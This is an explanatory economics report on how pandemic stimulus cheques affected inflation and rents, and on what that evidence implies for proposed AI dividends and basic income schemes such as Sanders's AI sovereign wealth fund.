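The United States came closer to paying almost everyone during the COVID-19 pandemic than any other large rich country has. The government sent most adults three payments, of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400, with similar or smaller amounts for children. People with high incomes received less or nothing. In the second half of 2021, the government also paid most parents a monthly child tax credit.

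Berger, Gee and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulating Auto Markets*, put the payments they study at nearly $900 billion, about 4 percent of one year's GDP. The payments were part of nearly $5 trillion in total pandemic support, which included aid to businesses and local governments, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Much Did COVID Stimulus Checks Spur Inflation?* (2026). The government borrowed the money, so nobody's taxes went up at the time. The Federal Reserve kept interest rates near zero until March 2022.

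Hardship fell sharply, as Fortune (2023) reports from a Census Bureau survey. But inflation reached 7.9 percent in the year to February 2022, and economists disagree about how much of it the support caused:

- In October 2021, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that the largest relief law of 2021 would add about 0.3 percentage points a year, according to International Business Times' *Stimulus Checks Keep On Coming*. They based this on how much the law would increase job vacancies relative to unemployment.
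- Five months later, Jordà, Liu and colleagues (2022), at the same bank, asked in *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* why American prices had risen faster than those in other rich countries. They estimated that fiscal support had added about 3 points by the end of 2021.
- A study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 2.6 of the 7.9 points to stimulus, Fortune reports.
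- di Giovanni, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Inflationary Impact of Fiscal Stimulus under Supply Constraints*, attributed about two-thirds of the inflation in their model to higher demand, and at least half of that to fiscal stimulus. Stimulus would then account for a third or more of the total.

None of these figures is for the cheques alone. If every dollar of the $5 trillion had been equally inflationary, the $900 billion would account for about half a percentage point of the 3-point estimate. The true figure could be higher, because families probably spent more of each dollar than businesses that received loans. But Jordà and colleagues warned that prices might have fallen outright without the support, Financial Advisor reports, so some of the added inflation may have been welcome.

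Berger and colleagues studied the effect of household payments alone on the car market. They compared neighbourhoods whose residents qualified for more money with those whose residents qualified for less, and found that people spent about 47 cents of each dollar, including 19 cents on cars. The payments led to more than 5 million extra purchases of new and used cars between 2020 and 2022, but they explain less than a fifth of the roughly 25 percent rise in car prices.

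Because this comparison would miss a nationwide price rise, they used a model to estimate the effect on prices. In the model, families who buy new cars trade in their old ones, which adds to the supply of used cars and keeps prices down. Trade-ins have less of this effect when new cars are scarce, as they were in 2021.

### Why it is hard to divide the blame

Factories and ports were disrupted when the cheques arrived. CEPR (2022), a think tank, argued that a semiconductor shortage was the main reason for the jump in car prices, and that most of the inflation gap between the United States and Europe would disappear if vehicles were excluded. People were also buying goods instead of restaurant meals and holidays, and credit was cheap.

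When higher demand and reduced supply interact to raise prices, there may be no single correct way to divide the rise between them. Suppose that buyers normally want 100 cars a month and factories can build up to 110 at the same cost per car. Prices don't change if cheques raise demand to 110, or if a chip shortage instead cuts capacity to 100. But if both happen, 110 buyers compete for 100 cars and the price rises. Removing either the cheques or the shortage from this example eliminates the whole rise, so a researcher would attribute all of it to whichever one they removed.

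The pandemic is therefore good evidence that large borrowed payments can raise prices when supply is tight, but it doesn't give a figure that applies to other years. A tax-funded basic income would add much less demand per dollar. It would also tend to raise prices once, when it began, rather than every year. A basic income funded by borrowing would be more worrying than the cheques were, because paying $12,000 a year to every American adult costs more than $3 trillion, over three times the $900 billion, and the government would have to borrow it again every year.

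### Would landlords get the money?

Housing supply is the most likely to stay tight for years. The closest evidence comes from housing subsidies, and it is mixed. Scott Susin (2002) estimated that vouchers, which pay part of a poor family's rent, had raised rents for low-income households by 16 percent in the 90 largest American metropolitan areas. Gabrielle Fack (2006) found that in France, an extra euro of housing benefit raised new claimants' rents by 78 cents. But Michael Eriksen and Amanda Ross (2015), who followed the same American homes over time, found that additional vouchers did not raise rents overall. Rents rose most for homes near the maximum rent that vouchers covered, in cities where it was hard to build.

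An American experiment in the 1970s came closer to a universal payment by offering a housing allowance to every qualifying low-income household in the areas around Green Bay, Wisconsin, and South Bend, Indiana. Researchers found hardly any effect on rents. The allowance mostly freed up recipients' income for other spending, so demand for housing rose only a little. Neither area had the severe housing shortages of cities like San Francisco.

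Cash should raise rents less than housing vouchers do, because people can spend it on anything. Recipients in the American trial spent only about 3 cents of each extra dollar on housing. A voucher may also cover most of the extra rent on a more expensive flat, which gives the tenant little reason to look for a cheaper one, while someone with cash keeps whatever she saves.

Suppose every tenant wanted 4 percent more housing at the old rents, in line with the increase in the trial. The effect on rents would be approximately

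rise in rents = 4% / (*e* + *s*)

where *e* is the percentage by which tenants cut back when rents rise by 1 percent, and *s* is the percentage by which builders and landlords provide more. If *e* is 1, rents rise by 4 percent where nobody can build and by 1 percent where *s* is 3. Even the 4 percent rise would take only a small part of a payment as large as the trial's. A permanent payment might raise demand for housing more than a three-year trial did, though, because people could safely sign a lease or take out a mortgage that they needed it to afford.

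A tax-funded payment gives poorer people more to spend and richer people less, so rents would probably rise for cheap flats and might fall for expensive ones. A national payment would also be the same amount in Cleveland as in Manhattan, so people who depend less on a big-city wage could move somewhere cheaper. That would ease rents in the most crowded cities but raise them in the places people moved to, at least until enough new homes were built. Building them could take longer if the central bank had raised interest rates to control inflation, because construction would cost more.

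## What the evidence implies for AI dividends and basic income

In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed paying everyone in the country from AI profits rather than from taxes on wages. None of these plans has become law, and most do not specify the amount or the source of the money.

### From cash to ownership

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, sort such plans by how much control citizens would get over the capital that produces the income. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI and robots able to do people's jobs. Under a basic income, the government sends cash and citizens control the capital only through their votes. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and pays out the returns. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of their own.

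The usual argument for ownership is that a state might stop paying people once it no longer needs their labour. Trammell and Ho think this may be too gloomy, since rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the old.

Elon Musk's "universal high income" is at the cash end of the range of proposals. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes his prediction that work will be optional in less than 20 years. The quotations don't specify a payment amount, a tax to fund it or a start date.

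In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, a significant fraction of workers will probably need long-term income support. Taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could fund it. Anthropic's policy framework of the same name recommends measures such as wage insurance and retraining if unemployment is about 5 percent, and larger unemployment benefits at 10 percent. Anthropic considers a basic income only for unprecedented unemployment, where it says it is less sure of the right answers.

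The largest sums come from a scenario in *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In the scenario, which the group calls a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes its "citizen's dividend". AI takes most white-collar jobs, and the government pays each person $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The payment rises with the production of compute, the processing power that AI runs on. According to Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the money comes from fees for compute and robot permits, and every adult would get $1 million by 2035. The accounts differ on the amount, but both describe cash payments that give citizens no ownership stake.

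OpenAI prefers a fund. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes its plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in the firms that use AI, and could pay the returns to every citizen. The plan leaves open where the first money would come from. Gardels notes that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept every share, it would own this much of each company after *n* years:

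1 − 0.975ⁿ

That is 22 percent after ten years and half after about 27. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* dismisses them as marketing. But The Decoder reports that they include higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and on companies' AI earnings, and OpenAI's investors would presumably pay some of those taxes.

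Two candidates for Congress campaigned on an "AI dividend". *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (Knight, 2026) reports that Talarico wants every citizen to own a piece of the AI companies and receive "royalty checks". That could mean a state fund or personal shares. Alex Bores, in New York, compared his version to fire insurance, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). He told Semafor that government stakes in AI companies and a tax on AI use would fund it, and that payments would begin automatically when economic indicators reached set levels.

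### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

The most detailed plan is Vermont Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would tax companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI models, data centres, AI hardware or advanced robotics. Each company would pay the tax once, by issuing enough new shares to give the government half of the company. Whenever it issued more shares, it would have to give the government a matching number. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares.

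Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. With about 342 million residents and a GDP of roughly $32 trillion, the arithmetic is

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

$350 billion / 342 million = about $1,020 per person

$350 billion / $32 trillion = about 1.1 percent of GDP

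A payment of $12,000 per person would need a fund of about $82 trillion, more than two and a half times GDP.

| | Size relative to the economy | Source of the money | Duration | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siaya grants, Kenya | 16% of paid villages' GDP in the peak year | foreign donors | one grant | a third of households in paid villages |
| Kenyan basic income villages | 11–15% of village spending | foreign donors | one grant, 2 years or 12 years | every adult in paid villages |
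| Alaska | under 2% of GDP (2018) | invested oil revenue | yearly since 1982 | 84% of residents (2024) |
| Iran, from 2010 | 6–7% of GDP | higher energy prices, central bank money | monthly, but soon lost half its value | nearly everyone |
| Sanders's bill | 1.1% of GDP | half the shares of AI companies | yearly, if Congress agrees | everyone |
| OpenAI's fund | not set | not set | not set | every citizen |
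| AI Futures Project's dividend | about 20% of today's GDP at first | compute and robot permits | from 2033, rising fast | every adult |

Sanders's dividend would be about as large as the one Alaska paid in 2025, so Alaska is the best guide to its effects. A payment of that size probably wouldn't cause a large fall in employment, and it would help the poorest families most. Nobody has tried a permanent payment of 20 percent of GDP. Malawi's grants are larger relative to the local economy, but each adult receives only one and there are no results yet.

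The bill doesn't guarantee even the $1,020. It caps withdrawals at 5 percent of the fund's value, and Congress would decide how to divide the money between payments and spending on health care, education and housing. Alaska's legislators make a similar choice every year, and the bill cites Alaska's dividends as a precedent.

The fund's dividend income would also fall short of the full payment. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares, but American companies typically pay dividends of only 1 or 2 percent of their value. At 1.5 percent, the fund would receive $105 billion, or about $310 per person. To pay the full amount, the commission would have to choose to sell shares, or Congress would have to raise another $245 billion through taxes or borrowing.

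BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on 18 June. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, which is unlikely under Republican control, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The general idea of giving the public a share in AI has wider support. Fortune (2026) quotes President Trump on "giving back something to the public", and Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership* reports Vice President Vance as saying that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies.

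### Are AI shares like oil?

Supporters of a public fund say AI is a shared resource, like Alaska's oil. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that companies trained AI on humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the profits. He cites Norway's oil fund, now worth more than $2 trillion.

This argument is about who deserves the money. Whether the money would still be there after the tax is a separate question, and oil is a more doubtful comparison for it. If a barrel costs $30 to produce and sells for $70, a government can take much of the $40 difference and the company will still pump the oil. An AI company's share price depends on the profits investors expect from models and data centres it hasn't built yet. If they expect the government to take half, they may invest less.

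A one-time tax on existing shares can't discourage investments that companies have already made. But the bill would also apply to later share issues and to any start-up whose sales pass $200 million, so investors would have to plan for the tax.

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, explains the dilution. A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the government, which would halve every existing owner's stake. The government's directors would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even when this reduced profit. The think tank worries that companies would seek political favours, and that government directors with the same instructions at rival firms would weaken competition. The bill forbids these directors to coordinate, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

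Sanders wants public directors so that they can block decisions that would hurt people. That is a serious argument for public control, but it conflicts with the promise of a large dividend, because investors would pay less for a company that might sacrifice profit. The $7 trillion estimate is based on the prices of companies that are free to pursue profit.

Oil also can't leave Alaska, but critics quoted by The Center Square predict that AI companies would move abroad. The bill has rules against that, but a company can shift profits without moving its staff, for example by letting a foreign subsidiary own its software and charge it royalties.

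Alaska's fund is safer than Sanders's would be because it invests around the world. A fund that held only AI shares would pay about $510 per person if their prices halved. The bill averages the fund's value over one year, while Alaska uses five, so payments would follow the market closely. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses. The government wouldn't have to cover them, but households would get smaller cheques.

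A good reason to accept some of this risk is that the dividend would probably rise when people needed it, because AI companies would be worth more if AI replaced many workers. If AI disappoints, the dividend would fall, but more people would still have their jobs. This protection fails if competition leaves AI companies with little profit. Workers would then lose their jobs to cheap AI while the fund shrank, although they would pay less for what AI produces. OpenAI's plan to also invest in companies that use AI would reduce that risk.

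### Could AI pay for a full basic income?

Rich countries collect most of their taxes from wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that if AI replaces human labour, this revenue may shrink just when governments need it most.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simple model to examine where the income would go instead. In the model, machines do physical work, and either people or AI must direct them. Wages keep a stable share of income while AI is only a tool, but that share falls towards zero once AI can direct the machines alone.

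Suppose each robot needs one operator. If companies can copy an AI operator almost for free, operators are plentiful and robots are scarce, so most of the income goes to whoever owns the robots and computers rather than to the owners of the software. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality in a lasting way are universal basic capital and a basic income funded by taxes on capital. This favours the permit fees in the AI Futures Project's scenario over a tax on wages. But by design, the model omits how people and markets would respond, so it can't show how high such taxes could go before companies built fewer robots.

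Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI must become to fund a transfer of 11 percent of GDP, roughly $12,000 for each American adult. If the government collects 14.5 percent of AI income, which he estimates is the current effective federal tax rate on companies, AI must be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks machines can do. The required multiple falls to 3.2 if the government collects a third.

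These multiples look achievable, but they hide an impossible condition. In Nayebi's model,

transfer = share collected × (1 − operating costs) × AI income

with the transfer and AI income measured as shares of GDP. He puts operating costs at 60 percent, so the government gets 0.145 × 0.4, or 5.8 cents of each dollar of AI income. To pay out 11 percent of GDP, it would need AI income of 190 percent of GDP, and no part of an economy can earn more than the whole. If the government collects a third, AI income must still be 83 percent of GDP. Of the seven collection rates that Nayebi tests, only the two highest, Japan's 29.7 percent and the one-third rate, are possible at all.

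Another flaw in his production formula is that, with the values he uses, making AI more productive lowers total output unless capital or labour increases. His multiples therefore deserve little weight. His broader conclusion that the government's share matters as much as the technology still holds, and even seems understated. At the current rate, AI could not fund a $12,000 basic income, however capable it became, unless it also became much cheaper to run. Even a transfer as small as Sanders's dividend would need AI income of about 19 percent of GDP.

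Nayebi also identifies a trade-off. A few dominant AI companies would earn larger profits that the government could tax and share out, but they would charge higher prices and make everyone depend on them. With stronger competition, consumers would get more of the gains through lower prices, and the government would have less profit to tax.

### Would displaced workers create slack?

In Siaya, grants raised output with almost no inflation, probably because businesses had time to serve more customers. AI could create similar conditions in a rich country. If it replaces a million office workers, their employers can produce as much as before, and the workers are free to do other work. Extra spending could then lead to more restaurant meals and home care instead of higher prices.

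But a worker who has lost her job can't always meet new demand as easily as an idle mill can. The Siaya miller already had the machine and knew how to use it. An unemployed accountant can't repair a boiler without retraining, so if people spend their dividends on boiler repairs, plumbers will charge more until others learn the trade. AI might shorten the training, or it might take over the jobs she would retrain for.

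Displacement would also change how a payment affects demand. The Kenyan grants came on top of people's usual earnings. If the accountant loses a salary of $60,000 and gets $1,020 from a public fund, she will spend much less. Her old employer makes more profit, but its shareholders probably spend a smaller share of it than she spent of her salary. The payment would then offset part of the fall in spending and would be unlikely to cause much inflation. The greatest risk of inflation would come from a large payment that began while most people still had their jobs, which is an argument for triggers like those Bores proposed.

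### Money from outside

Donors abroad paid for the Kenyan grants, so no neighbour had to spend less to fund them. Most of the money for an American AI dividend would come from other Americans. Funding it with a tax on shares would avoid the main drawback in Daruich and Fernández's model, because such a tax doesn't reduce the reward for an extra hour of work. Gardels notes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of shares. Moving money from them to everyone else would raise total spending, though by less than the same amount from a foreign donor.

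Some of the money would come from outside the United States, because American AI companies sell worldwide. Profits from customers in Germany or Brazil would enter the country much as oil revenue enters Alaska.

Money flows out of the countries where those customers live. Kenya, for example, has no AI companies whose shares it could tax to fund a dividend. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, profits that go to foreign owners benefit a country's residents as little as profits kept by an AI that nobody controls. A country like Kenya could tax AI use within its borders, but its own businesses and consumers would probably pay part of that tax. The places with the best evidence that cash transfers help a local economy may be the least able to fund transfers from AI.

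### Imports and cheaper goods

Traders helped keep prices down in the villages and towns by bringing in goods from elsewhere. The United States can import more too, but its imports are only about a seventh of GDP, and most of what people buy is local. If many rich countries started paying dividends at the same time, they would also compete for the same imports.

AI could keep prices down, as traders did. If it makes software, legal advice and factory goods much cheaper to produce, people can buy more of them without pushing up prices. The AI Futures Project expects most prices to fall steeply. But people would spend part of their payments on things AI can't easily produce more of. Nayebi mentions care and other work that machines don't do, which tends to become relatively more expensive as the rest of the economy gets more productive. In the Philippines, higher prices for just a few fresh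 foods may have harmed children's growth.

An average can hide this. Suppose the prices of everything AI produces fall by 80 percent, while housing and care become 60 percent more expensive. For a household that spends half its money on each, the cost of living changes by

0.5 × (−80%) + 0.5 × 60% = −10%

For a poorer household that spends 80 percent of its budget on housing and care, costs rise by 32 percent. Official figures could show falling prices while the family that most needed the dividend became worse off. For the same reason, a payment tied to the production of compute might not cover the rent, even if it were adjusted for average prices and could buy a lot of software.

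### Land and housing

Rent increases are a minor problem for a payment as small as Sanders's. If people spent the same share of it on housing as recipients in the American trial did, they would spend about $30 of the $1,020 a year. At the same rate, a payment of $25,000 would add $750 per person to housing demand, and people who could count on it for life might spend a larger share.

Robots could make building cheaper, which would help wherever there is land and permission to build, but they can't create more land near the centre of San Francisco. People who no longer have to commute could move to cheaper places, but the owners of AI companies would bid for the best locations with far more money than anyone living on a dividend.

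A government could recover part of any rise in land values with a land tax, one of the options Growiec and colleagues survey. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, so in this respect land is more like oil than AI shares are.

### Jobs to return to

The studies in Kenya, Iran and Alaska found little sign that people stop working when they get cash. This is evidence about how many people want to work. AI might change how many workers employers want, and the studies provide no evidence about that.

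Suppose 100 people in a town want jobs and a basic income lowers this to 97. If employers have 100 jobs to fill, employment falls by 3. If AI has cut the number of jobs to 60, employment is 60 with or without the payment, and the payment only reduces the number of people looking for work from 40 to 37. A trial there would find that cash had no effect on employment, but only because there were too few jobs, so the result wouldn't be good news about work.

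The same example weakens the common objection that basic income leads people to work less. Working less lowers output when employers need everyone they can get, but if there are 60 jobs for 100 people, somebody else will take the hours. The 5 percent fall in recipients' earnings in the American trial would then matter much less.

AI could also reduce the number of jobs that spending creates. In Siaya, neighbours who received no transfer gained mainly through wages. A business that relies on AI might serve extra customers without hiring anyone, and the gain would go to whoever owns the machines. In Jones and Marinescu's calculation for Alaska, spending added back 1.0 of the 1.7 points of employment lost to the income effect. If each dollar created half as many jobs, spending would add back only 0.5 points, and the predicted fall in employment would grow from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

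More hopefully, a steady payment could let displaced workers take the risk of starting a business. Many Kenyan recipients opened shops. AI could do the accounts, advertising and legal work that a small business can't usually pay for, and Amodei expects tiny teams to build very large companies. Such businesses would help some people a great deal, but they wouldn't employ everyone who had lost a job, especially if thousands of people used the same tools to start similar ones.

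Amodei also considers finding meaning without work a bigger problem than money. The trials provide little evidence on this, because most participants still had a job, a farm or a shop. Payments promised for twelve years reduced depression in Kenyan villages where people worked as many hours as before. None of these studies tested whether payments would do the same for someone whose profession had disappeared.
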